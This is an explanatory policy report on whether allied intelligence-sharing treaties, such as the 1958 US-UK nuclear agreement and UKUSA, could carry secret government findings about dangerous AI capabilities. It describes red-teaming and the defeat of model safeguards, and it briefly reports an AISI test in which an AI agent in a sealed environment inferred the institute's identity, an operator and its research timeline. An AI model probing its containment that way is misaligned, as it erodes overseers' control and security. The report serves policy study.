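# Could allied intelligence-sharing agreements carry secret findings about dangerous AI capabilities?

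## What would be exchanged, and between whom

Since 2023 the British and American governments have tested advanced AI models for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a dangerous virus. They publish only some of their findings. In April 2024 they agreed to work together on this testing. Both governments have also long exchanged secrets with close allies about nuclear weapons and intercepted communications. Could an arrangement of that kind carry secret findings about AI models? How long would the findings stay secret, when people outside government can often test the same model or a similar one?

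### Testing for dangerous capabilities

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British government's testing body, listed four techniques when it first set out its approach. The cheapest is a bank of questions with a marking scheme. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model or break the safeguards that make it refuse. An agent evaluation gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. A human uplift study compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search.

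The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives examples of the results that testing produces. On a private bank of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, which models surpassed in 2024. In an uplift study on recovering live virus in a laboratory, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with a group that had only the internet.

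Scores like these depend heavily on how hard the testers try. The same model does better with well-written instructions, extra training on the task, or "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. On one public set of programming problems in late 2024, the best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The AI Security Institute's testers wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that they had a long way to go before they could claim to find the most a motivated user might get from a model. A score therefore shows only the least a model can do, and a low one may only mean that the testers haven't yet found the right method. A government with better testers may know things about a model that other people with the same model do not.

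### The testers

Developers test their own models, and outside testers check and add to that work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has over 100 technical staff, and counts "sharing findings with allies" among its tasks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists international counterparts, AI companies and national security partners among the recipients of the findings. AISI is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

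Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its agreements and assessments carry the abbreviation CAISI. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

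CAISI is smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026, with more than three times the staff. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. By either estimate, the country where most of the leading developers are based has the less well-funded public testing body, so an exchange would also send British findings to the US. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none credited to CAISI.

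The two bodies also have different instructions about allies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The list does not include sharing findings with friendly governments. The centre may lead only unclassified evaluations, although its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and experts from other agencies may take part. The most sensitive American findings could therefore end up with another agency that has its own secrecy rules and foreign partners.

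Private organisations also do some of the work. For its first public demonstrations, AISI drew on the security firm Trail of Bits and on METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study how AI systems behave. These organisations depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the large companies can limit that access or drop an evaluator, as AP noted.

### Why some results stay unpublished

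AISI has given several reasons for withholding material. In its 2024 statement, it kept the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. A developer might, for instance, train a model on the test tasks. AISI also said it would publish only some results, with restrictions on commercial secrets and information that bears on national security. In the Trends Report, it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because they could be misused.

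Governments can also withhold results for reasons that have little to do with any one finding. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times). Internal testing continued. There was at least one exception to the halt, a joint assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI and AISI published on 23 July, but in November AP still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

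Not all unpublished results are dangerous. The hard case for an alliance is a hazardous finding, meaning a result whose disclosure could itself help someone cause harm.

### What a finding contains

Even a hazardous finding is rarely dangerous all the way through. Take an invented case. Testers want to know whether a new model, call it Heron, can break into the control software of a waterworks. They build a mock waterworks and let Heron attack it ten times. Their report to ministers has three layers:

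- The headline result is that Heron took control in six attempts out of ten.
- The test method is the mock waterworks, the tools that Heron had, and the instructions that raised its success from one attempt in ten to six.
- The hazardous detail is a flaw that Heron found in a real manufacturer's software, which nobody has yet repaired, together with working code to exploit it.

Governments often publish headline results. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested the model on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models reached step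 28.5 on average. A criminal could learn from this which model to try, but little else. Anyone with access to the model and a comparable test could also get roughly the same result, so headline results are the least harmful layer to disclose and usually the easiest to reproduce.

The test method is harder to classify. To repeat the Heron experiment, an outsider would need the skill, money and time to build something like the mock waterworks and find instructions that work as well. But some methods are already public. One of the tests for Kimi K3 was ExploitBench, a published set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A method can be harmful in the wrong hands if it shows how to get a model to do dangerous work, and it becomes less useful as a test once developers can prepare for it.

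Hazardous details can do harm immediately. How easily an outsider could reproduce them depends on what they are. A software flaw would exist even if Heron had never run, so another model or a patient person may also find it. The flaw stops being dangerous once the manufacturer has repaired it and customers have installed the repair. Instructions for making a pathogen do not become safe in this way.

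This creates a trade-off for allies, because making the exchange more useful also gives more people the dangerous details. The headline result is the safest thing to send, but a foreign government that receives only "six out of ten" cannot tell whether the testers worked for two days or two months, or whether the mock waterworks resembled its own. It needs the method to check the claim, and it needs to know the flaw, or at least have a repair, to protect its own waterworks. The manufacturer then has to know as well.

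### Who else can reach the model

How fast an outsider could reproduce any of this also depends on which of three broad kinds of access they have. Anyone can download, run and test the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make it work), and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or call them back. With a public service, people use the model over the internet while it stays on computers that the developer or a hosting company controls, so the operator can monitor requests, close accounts and change the safeguards. With restricted access, only chosen users get the model. Anthropic's Mythos began this way in the spring of 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that the company gave it to a group of American firms and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding critical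 flaws in software.

A model can move from one kind of access to another within days. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a public service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment between those dates, but the way the service was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests. If a secret about Kimi K3 looked reasonably safe on 20 July, many more people would have been able to discover it a week or two later.

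Government testers often have a fourth way in, pre-release access, which means the developer lets them test a model before its release. The version they test may also differ from the public one. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or missing safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. An outsider who wants the same result from the public version has to defeat the safeguards first, which can take a lot of work. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. Still, AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, so safeguards only delay an outsider, and the delay varies from model to model.

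### Three precedents and four requirements

Allies have made arrangements for comparable problems before. The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958, a treaty that binds both states, covers both information about nuclear weapons and materials for them.

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 US-UK agreement on intercepted communications, and its members exchange intercepts, assessments and other intelligence. No single public treaty covers the whole partnership, which relies on agreements between agencies and decades of practice.

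The arrangement closest in subject is the memorandum of understanding on AI safety that the British and American governments agreed on 1 April 2024 (the 2024 memorandum). It covers joint testing, shared methods and the exchange of information between the two countries' AI safety institutes. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes these as things the partners "intend" to do, which is the usual wording when governments do not mean to bind themselves.

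An exchange of hazardous findings would need four things, and none of these precedents is likely to supply all four. The first is a duty or settled habit of sharing, because a government that has found something alarming, perhaps about one of its own companies, will have reasons to keep quiet. The second is a say for the sender in who else sees the finding after the first recipient, whether that is a third government, a regulator or the manufacturer of the faulty software.

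An ally also needs access to the model, because if it cannot run the model it has to take the finding on trust. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, since the two governments controlled their own weapons, while private companies own most of the leading AI models and can attach conditions to their use. The last requirement is protection against leaks from staff and computer systems, including the testing equipment. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in April 2026 researchers put an AI agent inside a sealed test environment on AISI's own platform. Despite their initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

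Even if all four worked perfectly, the secret could still get out through independent rediscovery, when a non-member (a state, company or researcher not bound by the arrangement) reaches the same finding without a leak.

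## How the 1958 nuclear agreement makes sharing a duty

Of the three precedents, the 1958 agreement comes closest to a duty to share. The original text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), has twelve articles, and under the central ones each government "will" give the other information about nuclear weapons. The duty is heavily qualified, because the government that holds a secret decides whether sharing it would be too risky. Even so, Washington now needed a reason to refuse, and American officials had a lawful way to send London a warhead design, which would have broken the law before 1958.

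### How Britain got back in

British scientists worked with the Americans on the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress ended that partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act. The Act's stated purposes include "a program for the control of scientific and technical information" (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946), and its controls made no exception for Britain. Britain continued alone and tested its own bomb in October 1952.

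Congress rewrote the law in 1954 and allowed a little information to be shared. The new Act kept a category called Restricted Data, whose definition appears in the Foreign Office's *Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955), beside the agreement that the two countries signed that June. Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information falls into this category because of its subject, even if no official has read it, and stays there until officials remove it. American lawyers call such information "born secret".

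Under the 1955 agreement, each government could send what it thought necessary for making defence plans, training people and judging what enemies could do with atomic weapons. American law still barred the United States from sharing the internal design of its weapons with Britain. The United States could describe a bomb's size, weight, shape, explosive power, effects and delivery systems, but only if the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, and the Defense Department agreed that the details would reveal nothing important about the nuclear components.

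Congress removed that barrier in 1958 with an amendment that authorised the sharing of design information and struck out the ban on revealing the design of the nuclear components, according to legislative notes on CustomsMobile, a site that carries the US Code. For the closest kind of exchange, which helps an ally improve its own weapons, Congress required the ally to have already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The copy of the Code on Justia includes the same condition for transfers of non-nuclear weapon parts. The amendment became law on 2 July, and the two governments signed their agreement the next day. Its preamble states that both had made "substantial progress".

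Britain's own tests helped it qualify for the agreement. Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence told a House of Lords hearing that the treaty rested on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power, and that it was signed shortly after Britain had successfully tested a thermonuclear weapon (International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). This condition made sense because helping Britain improve its bombs did little to spread nuclear weapons when Britain already had them, and a country with its own programme could send something useful back.

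Progress alone was probably not enough, though. France tested a bomb in 1960, but Pitt-Rashid told the committee that the United States had no comparable agreement with any other country. He believed the American nuclear dialogue with France was nowhere near as deep as the one with Britain.

### What each government promised

Under Article I, each country "will" share information, materials and equipment with the other while both belong to an international defence arrangement and contribute substantially to it. The sender must determine that the cooperation will promote its own defence and security and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to them. The treaty doesn't define an unreasonable risk or provide a court to settle disputes. Under a clause added in 2024, the two governments settle disagreements by consulting each other, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms".

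Article II then divides the information into two categories, each with a different decision-maker. Paragraph A covers classified information that the governments jointly judge necessary for any of five purposes. Three of these came from the 1955 agreement: defence planning, training, and the assessment of potential enemies. The other two are developing delivery systems, such as missiles, and work on military reactors. Paragraph B covers other classified information about atomic weapons, including their design. The sender consults the recipient, then decides alone whether this information is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and make weapons.

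Suppose British engineers can't work out why one of their warhead components degrades in storage, and they believe an American laboratory has solved the same problem. If Britain asks for the answer, the United States has to consult, then decide whether the information is necessary to improve British weapons and whether sending it would be an unreasonable risk. US law must also permit the transfer, because Article V makes all cooperation subject to each country's laws. The United States can stop the exchange at any of these steps without breaking the treaty, but refusing even to consider the request would be much harder to reconcile with the text.

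A duty that leaves this much discretion depends on people who want to use it. *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004), a critical report for a disarmament research group that draws on ministers' answers to Parliament, gives some evidence of how they do. In 2002, 313 people from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads, visited the United States under the agreement, and 485 people came the other way. The British visitors went to 25 laboratories, factories, contractors and military sites. Officials and scientists from both countries also met for a periodic "Stocktake". These contacts matter because a government can only ask for a secret if it has some idea that the secret exists, and the agreement's articles can't provide that by themselves. A scientist who visits Los Alamos every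 few months is more likely to know what to ask for.

The same difficulty would arise with AI. If CAISI found that Heron, the invented model from the waterworks example, could take over a real control system, AISI would not know to request the finding unless someone had hinted at it. Regular contact between the testers might therefore matter as much as the wording of the obligation.

The treaty also deals with a private company, in a limited way. Under Article III, the American government promised to authorise "a person", which could mean a corporation, to sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, on terms the government accepted, and to pass on the classified information needed to build and run it. Washington could similarly promise not to stop an American developer from opening an AI model to British testers, though the developer would still have to agree.

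Finally, Article IV makes the recipient bear the risk of acting on shared information. The sender does not guarantee that the information is accurate, complete or suitable for a particular purpose. That term would be awkward for AI findings, because a low score on a capability test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. A government that relaxed its precautions because an ally had found no dangerous capability would have no claim against the ally if the finding was wrong.

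### What the recipient may do with a secret

Article V narrowly limits how the recipient may use the information. The 1958 text allows its use "exclusively" for preparing or carrying out defence plans in the two countries' mutual interests, unless they agree on a civil use. The governments later reworded the clause, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2014) added the evaluation of potential enemies' capabilities to the permitted uses. These limits suit nuclear weapons, whose designs have few uses outside defence, but would be a poor fit for a flaw in a water company's software. Britain would want to warn the company and the manufacturer, which isn't defence planning. Negotiators who copied Article V would have to allow civil protection without further agreement, or British officials might know about a danger and need American consent before they could fix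 it.

Article VI requires each government to give the information full protection under their joint security arrangements and its own laws, and never to let its standards fall below those in force when the treaty began. The sender can limit how widely the recipient distributes the information, specify which categories of people may see it, and add any other restrictions it thinks necessary. An American official could therefore send Britain a design and confine it to a few named teams at AWE.

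Article VII covers passing the information to a third country. Britain may give American information to another nation or an international organisation only if the United States has authorised it or has told Britain that it has already given that nation or organisation the same information. If Washington tells London that Canada already has a certain report, British officials can discuss it with Canadians without asking again, but they can't do so merely because a Canadian seems to know what is in it.

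This was looser than the rule of 1955, under which the sender had to have given the third country the information *and* to have expressly authorised the other government to discuss it. The current wording, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), keeps the two routes but spells out the legal steps for authorisation: the sender must confirm that it could lawfully have given the material to the third country itself. (A further exception deals with nuclear material that has been mixed with the recipient's own, which has no counterpart in information.)

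The exception for information the sender has already given a third country would be useful for AI. A software flaw may reach several governments within days, and officials who had to seek permission for every conversation would lose time they need for repairs. But the exception does not apply when the third country has made the discovery itself. If Canadian testers found Heron's flaw on their own, Britain could not use the American report to confirm or add to their finding until Washington agreed, even though the Canadians already knew the dangerous part. An AI agreement would need a rule for this case, because independent rediscovery is much more likely with AI.

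Under Article VIII the two governments keep agreed policies on classification and consult each other about them. This matters because their labels don't match. In 1958 the treaty covered information that either country marked "Confidential" or higher. The 2024 amendment extends coverage to Britain's "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE", a marking below Secret, and the United States agrees to protect such material under procedures set out in a separate instrument. The amendment also covers Controlled Unclassified Information, which the law requires officials to safeguard even though it is unclassified. An AI agreement would probably need a similar provision, because CAISI may lead only unclassified evaluations.

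Another change in 2024 requires anyone who wants to publish work that uses or derives from shared information to put it through both countries' reviews. AWE can accept this, but AISI publishes a good deal of research. If one American result influenced a British test, an American reviewer could have a say over the British paper. Scientists might then prefer not to receive the result.

Article XII makes the treaty slow to leave. The treaty as a whole ends only if both governments agree. Either can end the exchange of information under Article II by giving a year's notice, but only at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year period after that. If the periods run from 4 August 1958, when the treaty came into force, the next opportunity is in August 2028. Under the 2024 amendment, the duties to protect information already shared and control its onward transfer survive the treaty's end.

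### Smaller portions for other allies

Within a year of the British treaty, the United States had also concluded narrower agreements to share nuclear information with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. It shared information with NATO as a whole too, first under a 1955 agreement and then under a broader one of 1964. These agreements differ from the British treaty mainly in who decides what the recipient needs.

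| Agreement | Who decides what is necessary | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK, 1955 | Each sender | Planning, training and enemy capabilities; only the outside of weapons and their effects |
| NATO, 1955 | The United States, for American information | The same |
| US–UK, 1958 | Both governments jointly; for weapon design, the sender after consultation | Adds delivery systems, military reactors and help with improving weapons |
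| NATO, 1964 | The United States, for American information | Planning, training, enemy capabilities and delivery systems; no clause on improving members' weapons |

The NATO agreements also imposed closer supervision. The 1955 agreement, reprinted in the Foreign Office's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1956), required NATO to report to Washington on its use of the information and to list the documents transferred and the people who held certain categories of information. The articles of the 1958 treaty impose no such duty on Britain. Under the 1964 agreement, available on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl, a member state may show information it receives through NATO only to the particular people who need it for a NATO mission, and it needs American permission to pass the information to another member.

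New members do not get access to atomic information just by joining the alliance. When Croatia signed the 1964 agreement, President Obama had to determine that sharing with it would not pose an unreasonable risk. He then sent the agreement to Congress for a 60-day review, according to the U.S. Congress' *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2013). He wrote in his message that the agreement covered only atomic information, not transfers of weapons, nuclear material or equipment.

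AI findings could be shared in similar circles. A wide group of allies might receive headline results, and a smaller group the test methods. It is harder to decide who should receive hazardous details. Most NATO members needed to plan for nuclear weapons but not to build them, so the United States could withhold the most dangerous information without making the rest useless. But if AI can exploit a flaw in waterworks software, a small ally that uses the software is in as much danger as Britain. The outer circle can do without the details if the manufacturer can issue a repair that doesn't reveal how to exploit the flaw. Otherwise, the United States would have to choose between leaving an ally exposed and telling more people how the attack works.

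### Renewals and the 2024 amendment

The two governments first expanded the treaty within a year. In May 1959, according to the Prime Minister's statement in the UK Parliament record, they agreed that Britain could buy parts of nuclear weapons other than the warheads, and that each country could transfer nuclear materials to the other. These terms became Article III bis, which had an expiry date that the governments repeatedly extended. The 1994 version ran to 2004, the next to 2014 and the one after that to 2024.

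The deadline at the end of 2004 applied to the transfer of materials and equipment, as Pitt-Rashid confirmed to the Lords. The duty to exchange information would have continued without renewal. Reports of these renewals sometimes give the impression that the whole treaty was about to lapse. Chamberlain and colleagues, for example, wrote that it would "fall" without renewal, but Article XII does not support that reading.

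On 25 July 2024 Britain and the United States signed an amendment that removed the expiry date. It came into force on 14 November, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the aim as making the whole treaty "enduring". The amendment also added the new rules on unclassified information and publication, and let Britain supply naval reactor technology to the United States as well as receive it.

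Making the agreement permanent reduces public oversight, which was already limited. The Commons debate on the 1994 renewal began at 1.56 in the morning and lasted less than an hour and a half. In 2004 the British government would not give campaigners an official copy of the treaty as it then stood, so Butler (2004), in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, published a text assembled from public American sources. But each renewal gave Parliament a chance to ask questions. Seven MPs used the last one, in 2024, to seek a debate on whether the extension broke the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The government says the two treaties are consistent because the 1958 agreement does not allow either side to transfer actual weapons.

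At the Lords hearing, Pitt-Rashid first called many of the amendments "housekeeping", but withdrew the word when Lord Boateng asked whether it could describe removing a procedure for scrutiny. Pitt-Rashid later conceded that keeping the expiry date would have been no great disadvantage, though he did not expect Washington to react well. Scrutiny would be even harder under a secret agreement on AI. Parliament could not examine the findings in public, so a date on which ministers had to defend the arrangement might be one of its few checks.

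### Would the same bargain work for AI?

Both countries contributed to the nuclear bargain, and AI findings meet this condition better than the others. Pitt-Rashid accepted that Britain gains more from the treaty than the United States does, but he said the Americans get a separate scientific community that can examine shared problems independently, most of it among the roughly 7,000 people at AWE's main site. Britain can offer something comparable on AI because AISI is larger and better funded than CAISI. "Substantial progress" might then mean the ability to run serious evaluations, whether or not a country has built a leading model. But while AWE can examine a British warhead whenever it likes, AISI relies on developers to let it test their models and could contribute much less if they stopped.

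There does not appear to be any equivalent of Restricted Data for AI capabilities. A finding about nuclear weapon design might fall into the existing category because of its subject, but a finding about computer attacks or viruses would not. Officials can classify a report by their own testers as National Security Information, which the 2024 amendment describes as information that someone has determined to need protection. But a developer or a university may reach the same result before the government does, when no official has made it secret. The two governments would also have to agree on what their duty to share covered, a question that American law had largely answered for the negotiators of 1958.

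Government control over AI is weaker still. In 1958 the two states controlled the warheads and the information about them, and a private supplier of submarine reactors needed official permission to deal with Britain. An AI developer controls its own model and often learns what it can do before any government tests it. Washington could promise to share CAISI's findings, but it could promise to share what OpenAI or Anthropic found in their own tests only if the companies agreed or the law required them to hand it over.

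The biggest change since 1958 is the number of outsiders who could reproduce a secret finding. When the treaty was signed, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons. Spies had helped the Soviet programme, but even a government with stolen designs needed reactors or enrichment plants to make the fissile material. An outsider can repeat a test on an open-weight model with a copy of the model, suitable computers and enough skill. The nuclear comparison fits a restricted-access model better, at least until the developer releases it or a rival builds something similar.

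This makes speed more important than it was in 1958. A warhead design could stay useful and secret for decades, so it did little harm if two governments spent months deciding whether an exchange was necessary. An unrepaired software flaw may become public in that time. The governments could agree beforehand that certain findings, such as a working attack on a water or power system, always meet the test of necessity. When a discovery came, the sender would only have to judge the risk, and the agreement could set a deadline for that.

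## How Five Eyes controls who else sees shared information

The 1958 agreement requires someone to decide that nuclear information is necessary before a government sends it. Signals intelligence agencies, which intercept other countries' communications and break their codes, handle too many messages to make that decision for each one. Under the British–US Communication Intelligence Agreement of 5 March 1946, later called UKUSA, the two countries share nearly everything with each other by default and tightly control who else sees it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later.

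The agreement stayed secret for 64 years. The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946) gives 25 June 2010 as the date Britain opened its file. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, declassified drafts, minutes and revisions the same year. Most of these papers date from the 1940s and 1950s. The governments have published much less about the current rules, though official markings and a few public disputes give some idea of them.

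### Sharing by default

In October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, who ran Britain's codebreaking agency, went to Washington to propose that the wartime partnership continue. According to the minutes in NSA's *Joint Meeting of Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board* (1945), he wanted each country to have full access to the other's work. He said the branches of codebreaking were hard to separate, so limiting access to one would weaken the whole effort. Each country might still keep a few "domestic" problems to itself, but these would be "open reservations" that the other side knew about and accepted. Major General Clayton Bissell of the US Army wanted very few such reservations, because he thought they could make the partners suspicious of each other.

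NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) contains a draft that the two sides approved on 1 November. Under the draft, a government may withhold intercepted messages, decoded texts, translations, studies of message traffic and other products only if the other government agrees. It may withhold a method of producing them without the other's agreement when its "special interests" require, but it must notify the other government and describe what it is withholding. The withholding government judges whether its description adequately conveys why the method matters.

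If American codebreakers built a new machine to read a foreign navy's messages, they would have to send Britain the messages unless Britain agreed to an exception. They could withhold the machine's design, but they would have to tell the British that they were holding back an important new method.

These rules appear almost unaltered in a revision that NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had informally agreed by October 1956. (The text is in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file that begins with an earlier amendment.) An appendix requires each side to send its intercepts, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", along with information about its priorities and plans. Each side's liaison officers normally had free access to the parts of the other's agencies that produced the intelligence, except areas containing material outside the exchange.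 This gave them much the same chance as the visiting nuclear scientists to learn what information existed.

When the papers came out, Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described a deal to share nearly all intercepted radio material. But the appendices in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) let each country withhold where and how it had intercepted a message. Travis also told the Americans that they would get the factual product but only some of what British ministries concluded from it.

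The clearest difference from the 1958 nuclear agreement is that under UKUSA a government's material goes to its ally unless the government decides to withhold it, whereas nuclear material stays at home unless the government decides to share it.

| | UKUSA, as revised in 1956 | Nuclear agreement of 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Send everything in scope without waiting for a request | Send what one or both governments judge necessary |
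| Holding something back | Results: only if the other side agrees. Methods: the sender decides | The sender may refuse if it judges the risk unreasonable |
| What the ally learns about it | At least a description of what is missing | No general duty to describe it |
| Leaving | At any time, on notice | For information, at five-year intervals after a year's notice |

Being able to end the agreement easily probably made its generous sharing default more acceptable. In 1945, Commodore Thomas Inglis of the US Navy worried that British companies might get economic intelligence from American intercepts. Travis replied that the Americans could end the agreement whenever they liked.

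Sharing an intercept also risked less than sharing a warhead design, because an intercept usually contains someone else's secret rather than the sender's own. AI findings can contain either kind of secret. If AISI finds a dangerous capability in a Chinese model, it has little reason to hide the result from Washington, but an American finding about an American company's unreleased model is closer to a warhead design.

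### Second parties and third parties

Under the 1956 text, neither government may deal with a third party on communications intelligence until the other has agreed. The text defines third parties as all individuals or authorities outside the United States and the Commonwealth. Once the other government has agreed, the one that asked can carry out the agreed action however it thinks best, but it must share the results. The 1945 draft forbade both governments to tell any third party that the agreement existed. By 1956 they could do so if they both consented.

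Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not signed the agreement, but Britain and the United States did not treat them as third parties either. Britain had to keep the United States informed of its arrangements with them. The United States had to go through Britain to deal with Australia or New Zealand, and had to get Britain's views before completing any arrangement with Canada.

Canada was the easiest case. Travis said in 1945 that leaving it out would embarrass everyone concerned. In 1946 a Canadian official, Mr Crean, said Canada wanted to feel free to ask for intelligence that American centres had produced. According to minutes from USCIB, the American board that supervised this work, Canada was already getting French diplomatic translations from London and was willing to send its own communications intelligence to the US without a formal agreement. NSA says the agreement was extended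 to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* calls these three countries "Second Parties".

To earn this status, all three had formally promised by the mid-1950s to follow the agreement's security rules, and Britain would keep working with them only as long as they did. They also received less than Britain. Britain and the US each promised not to give them the other's reports without the other's consent, except where the two had agreed otherwise. The three received technical material only if the head of NSA or GCHQ thought it relevant to their work, and the agency that produced it could add restrictions. Exchanges between NSA and the centre in Melbourne, which British, Australian and New Zealand staff then ran together, were meant to be complete. But in special circumstances either side could withhold material at its own discretion, whereas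 Britain and the US needed each other's consent to withhold results.

Canada might join an AI exchange in a similar way. It could first promise to protect the findings, and then receive the test methods its own testers could use. The original partners could widen the exchange this way without renegotiating everything between themselves.

### One report, from interception to warning

In a hypothetical case, NSA intercepts messages in which criminals plan to use Heron, the AI model from the earlier examples, to attack waterworks. The criminals are looking for waterworks that use one manufacturer's control unit, and they mention several in Britain and Norway.

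An American officer writes the report and marks it. The classification, such as Secret or Top Secret, reflects how much damage disclosure could do. A further marking shows that the report contains signals intelligence, so a clearance alone is not enough to read it. In 1946 the agencies used the codeword CREAM for decoded messages, which were Top Secret, and IVORY for intelligence from the pattern of traffic, which was Secret. Only people who needed the information for their work and had been formally briefed about its source could see either kind. The two countries told each other which departments received it and roughly how many people they had briefed.

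The officer then adds a release marking. On an American document, "REL TO USA, FVEY" means all five countries may have it, while "NOFORN" means no foreign government or foreign national may. Whether the principle of default sharing is followed in practice depends on this marking. An officer who is in a hurry or afraid of making a mistake may choose NOFORN, because nobody is likely to punish excessive caution. British officials may then never learn that the report exists, and so never ask for it.

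Heron's report is marked for all five countries, so GCHQ receives it. A British analyst now wants to warn Norway, which isn't a member. The third-party rule requires her to ask NSA first. NSA can agree, refuse, or offer a less detailed version.

Originator control goes further than the third-party rule because it can also limit how information circulates within the recipient's own government. If the report carries the American marking "ORCON", the analyst needs permission before she gives it to an office that wasn't on the original distribution list or copies a paragraph into her own report. The originator can then track where its information goes and stop several agencies from repeating one source as though each had confirmed it. But every request takes time, and somebody at NSA has to be available to answer.

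The people who run the waterworks also need a warning, and most of them have no security clearance. The 1946 regulations covered a similar case in wartime, when an official who had not been briefed urgently needed the intelligence. He could receive a version that left out revealing names, times and positions and was worded so that nobody could trace it to intercepted communications. Intelligence agencies now call this a "tearline", after the line on a page below which the text is safe to tear off and hand over. A tearline for Heron might say that criminals are interested in a certain control unit, and that operators should disconnect it from the internet and install the latest update.

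Even then, the response could reveal the source. If every waterworks with that unit disconnected it on the same morning, the criminals might guess that someone was reading their messages. NSA's 1946 regulations required commanders to arrange something like a reconnaissance flight before attacking a target that intercepts had revealed, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. A passing tactical advantage generally did not justify risking a source. An agency that followed this principle strictly might leave the waterworks exposed for a while to protect an interception that could prevent worse attacks later.

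### When members hold back

The oldest failures in the record came from people who went around the proper channels. Bissell said in 1945 that two American wartime bodies, the Office of Strategic Services and the Office of War Information, had obtained decoded intelligence from the British in London. He mostly blamed the disorganised American administration. The negotiators wanted formal written channels partly to prevent a repeat, although such channels can't stop an insider from leaking deliberately.

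Withholding is harder to deal with, since an ally can do it without breaking any rule. In the best-known case, New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, in early 1985 because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut off much of the intelligence it supplied to New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to the country under their treaty with Australia. New Zealand remained in the signals intelligence partnership, and some cooperation between the agencies continued. Australia could still send New Zealand its own reports, but the third-party rule barred it from passing on American ones without Washington's permission.

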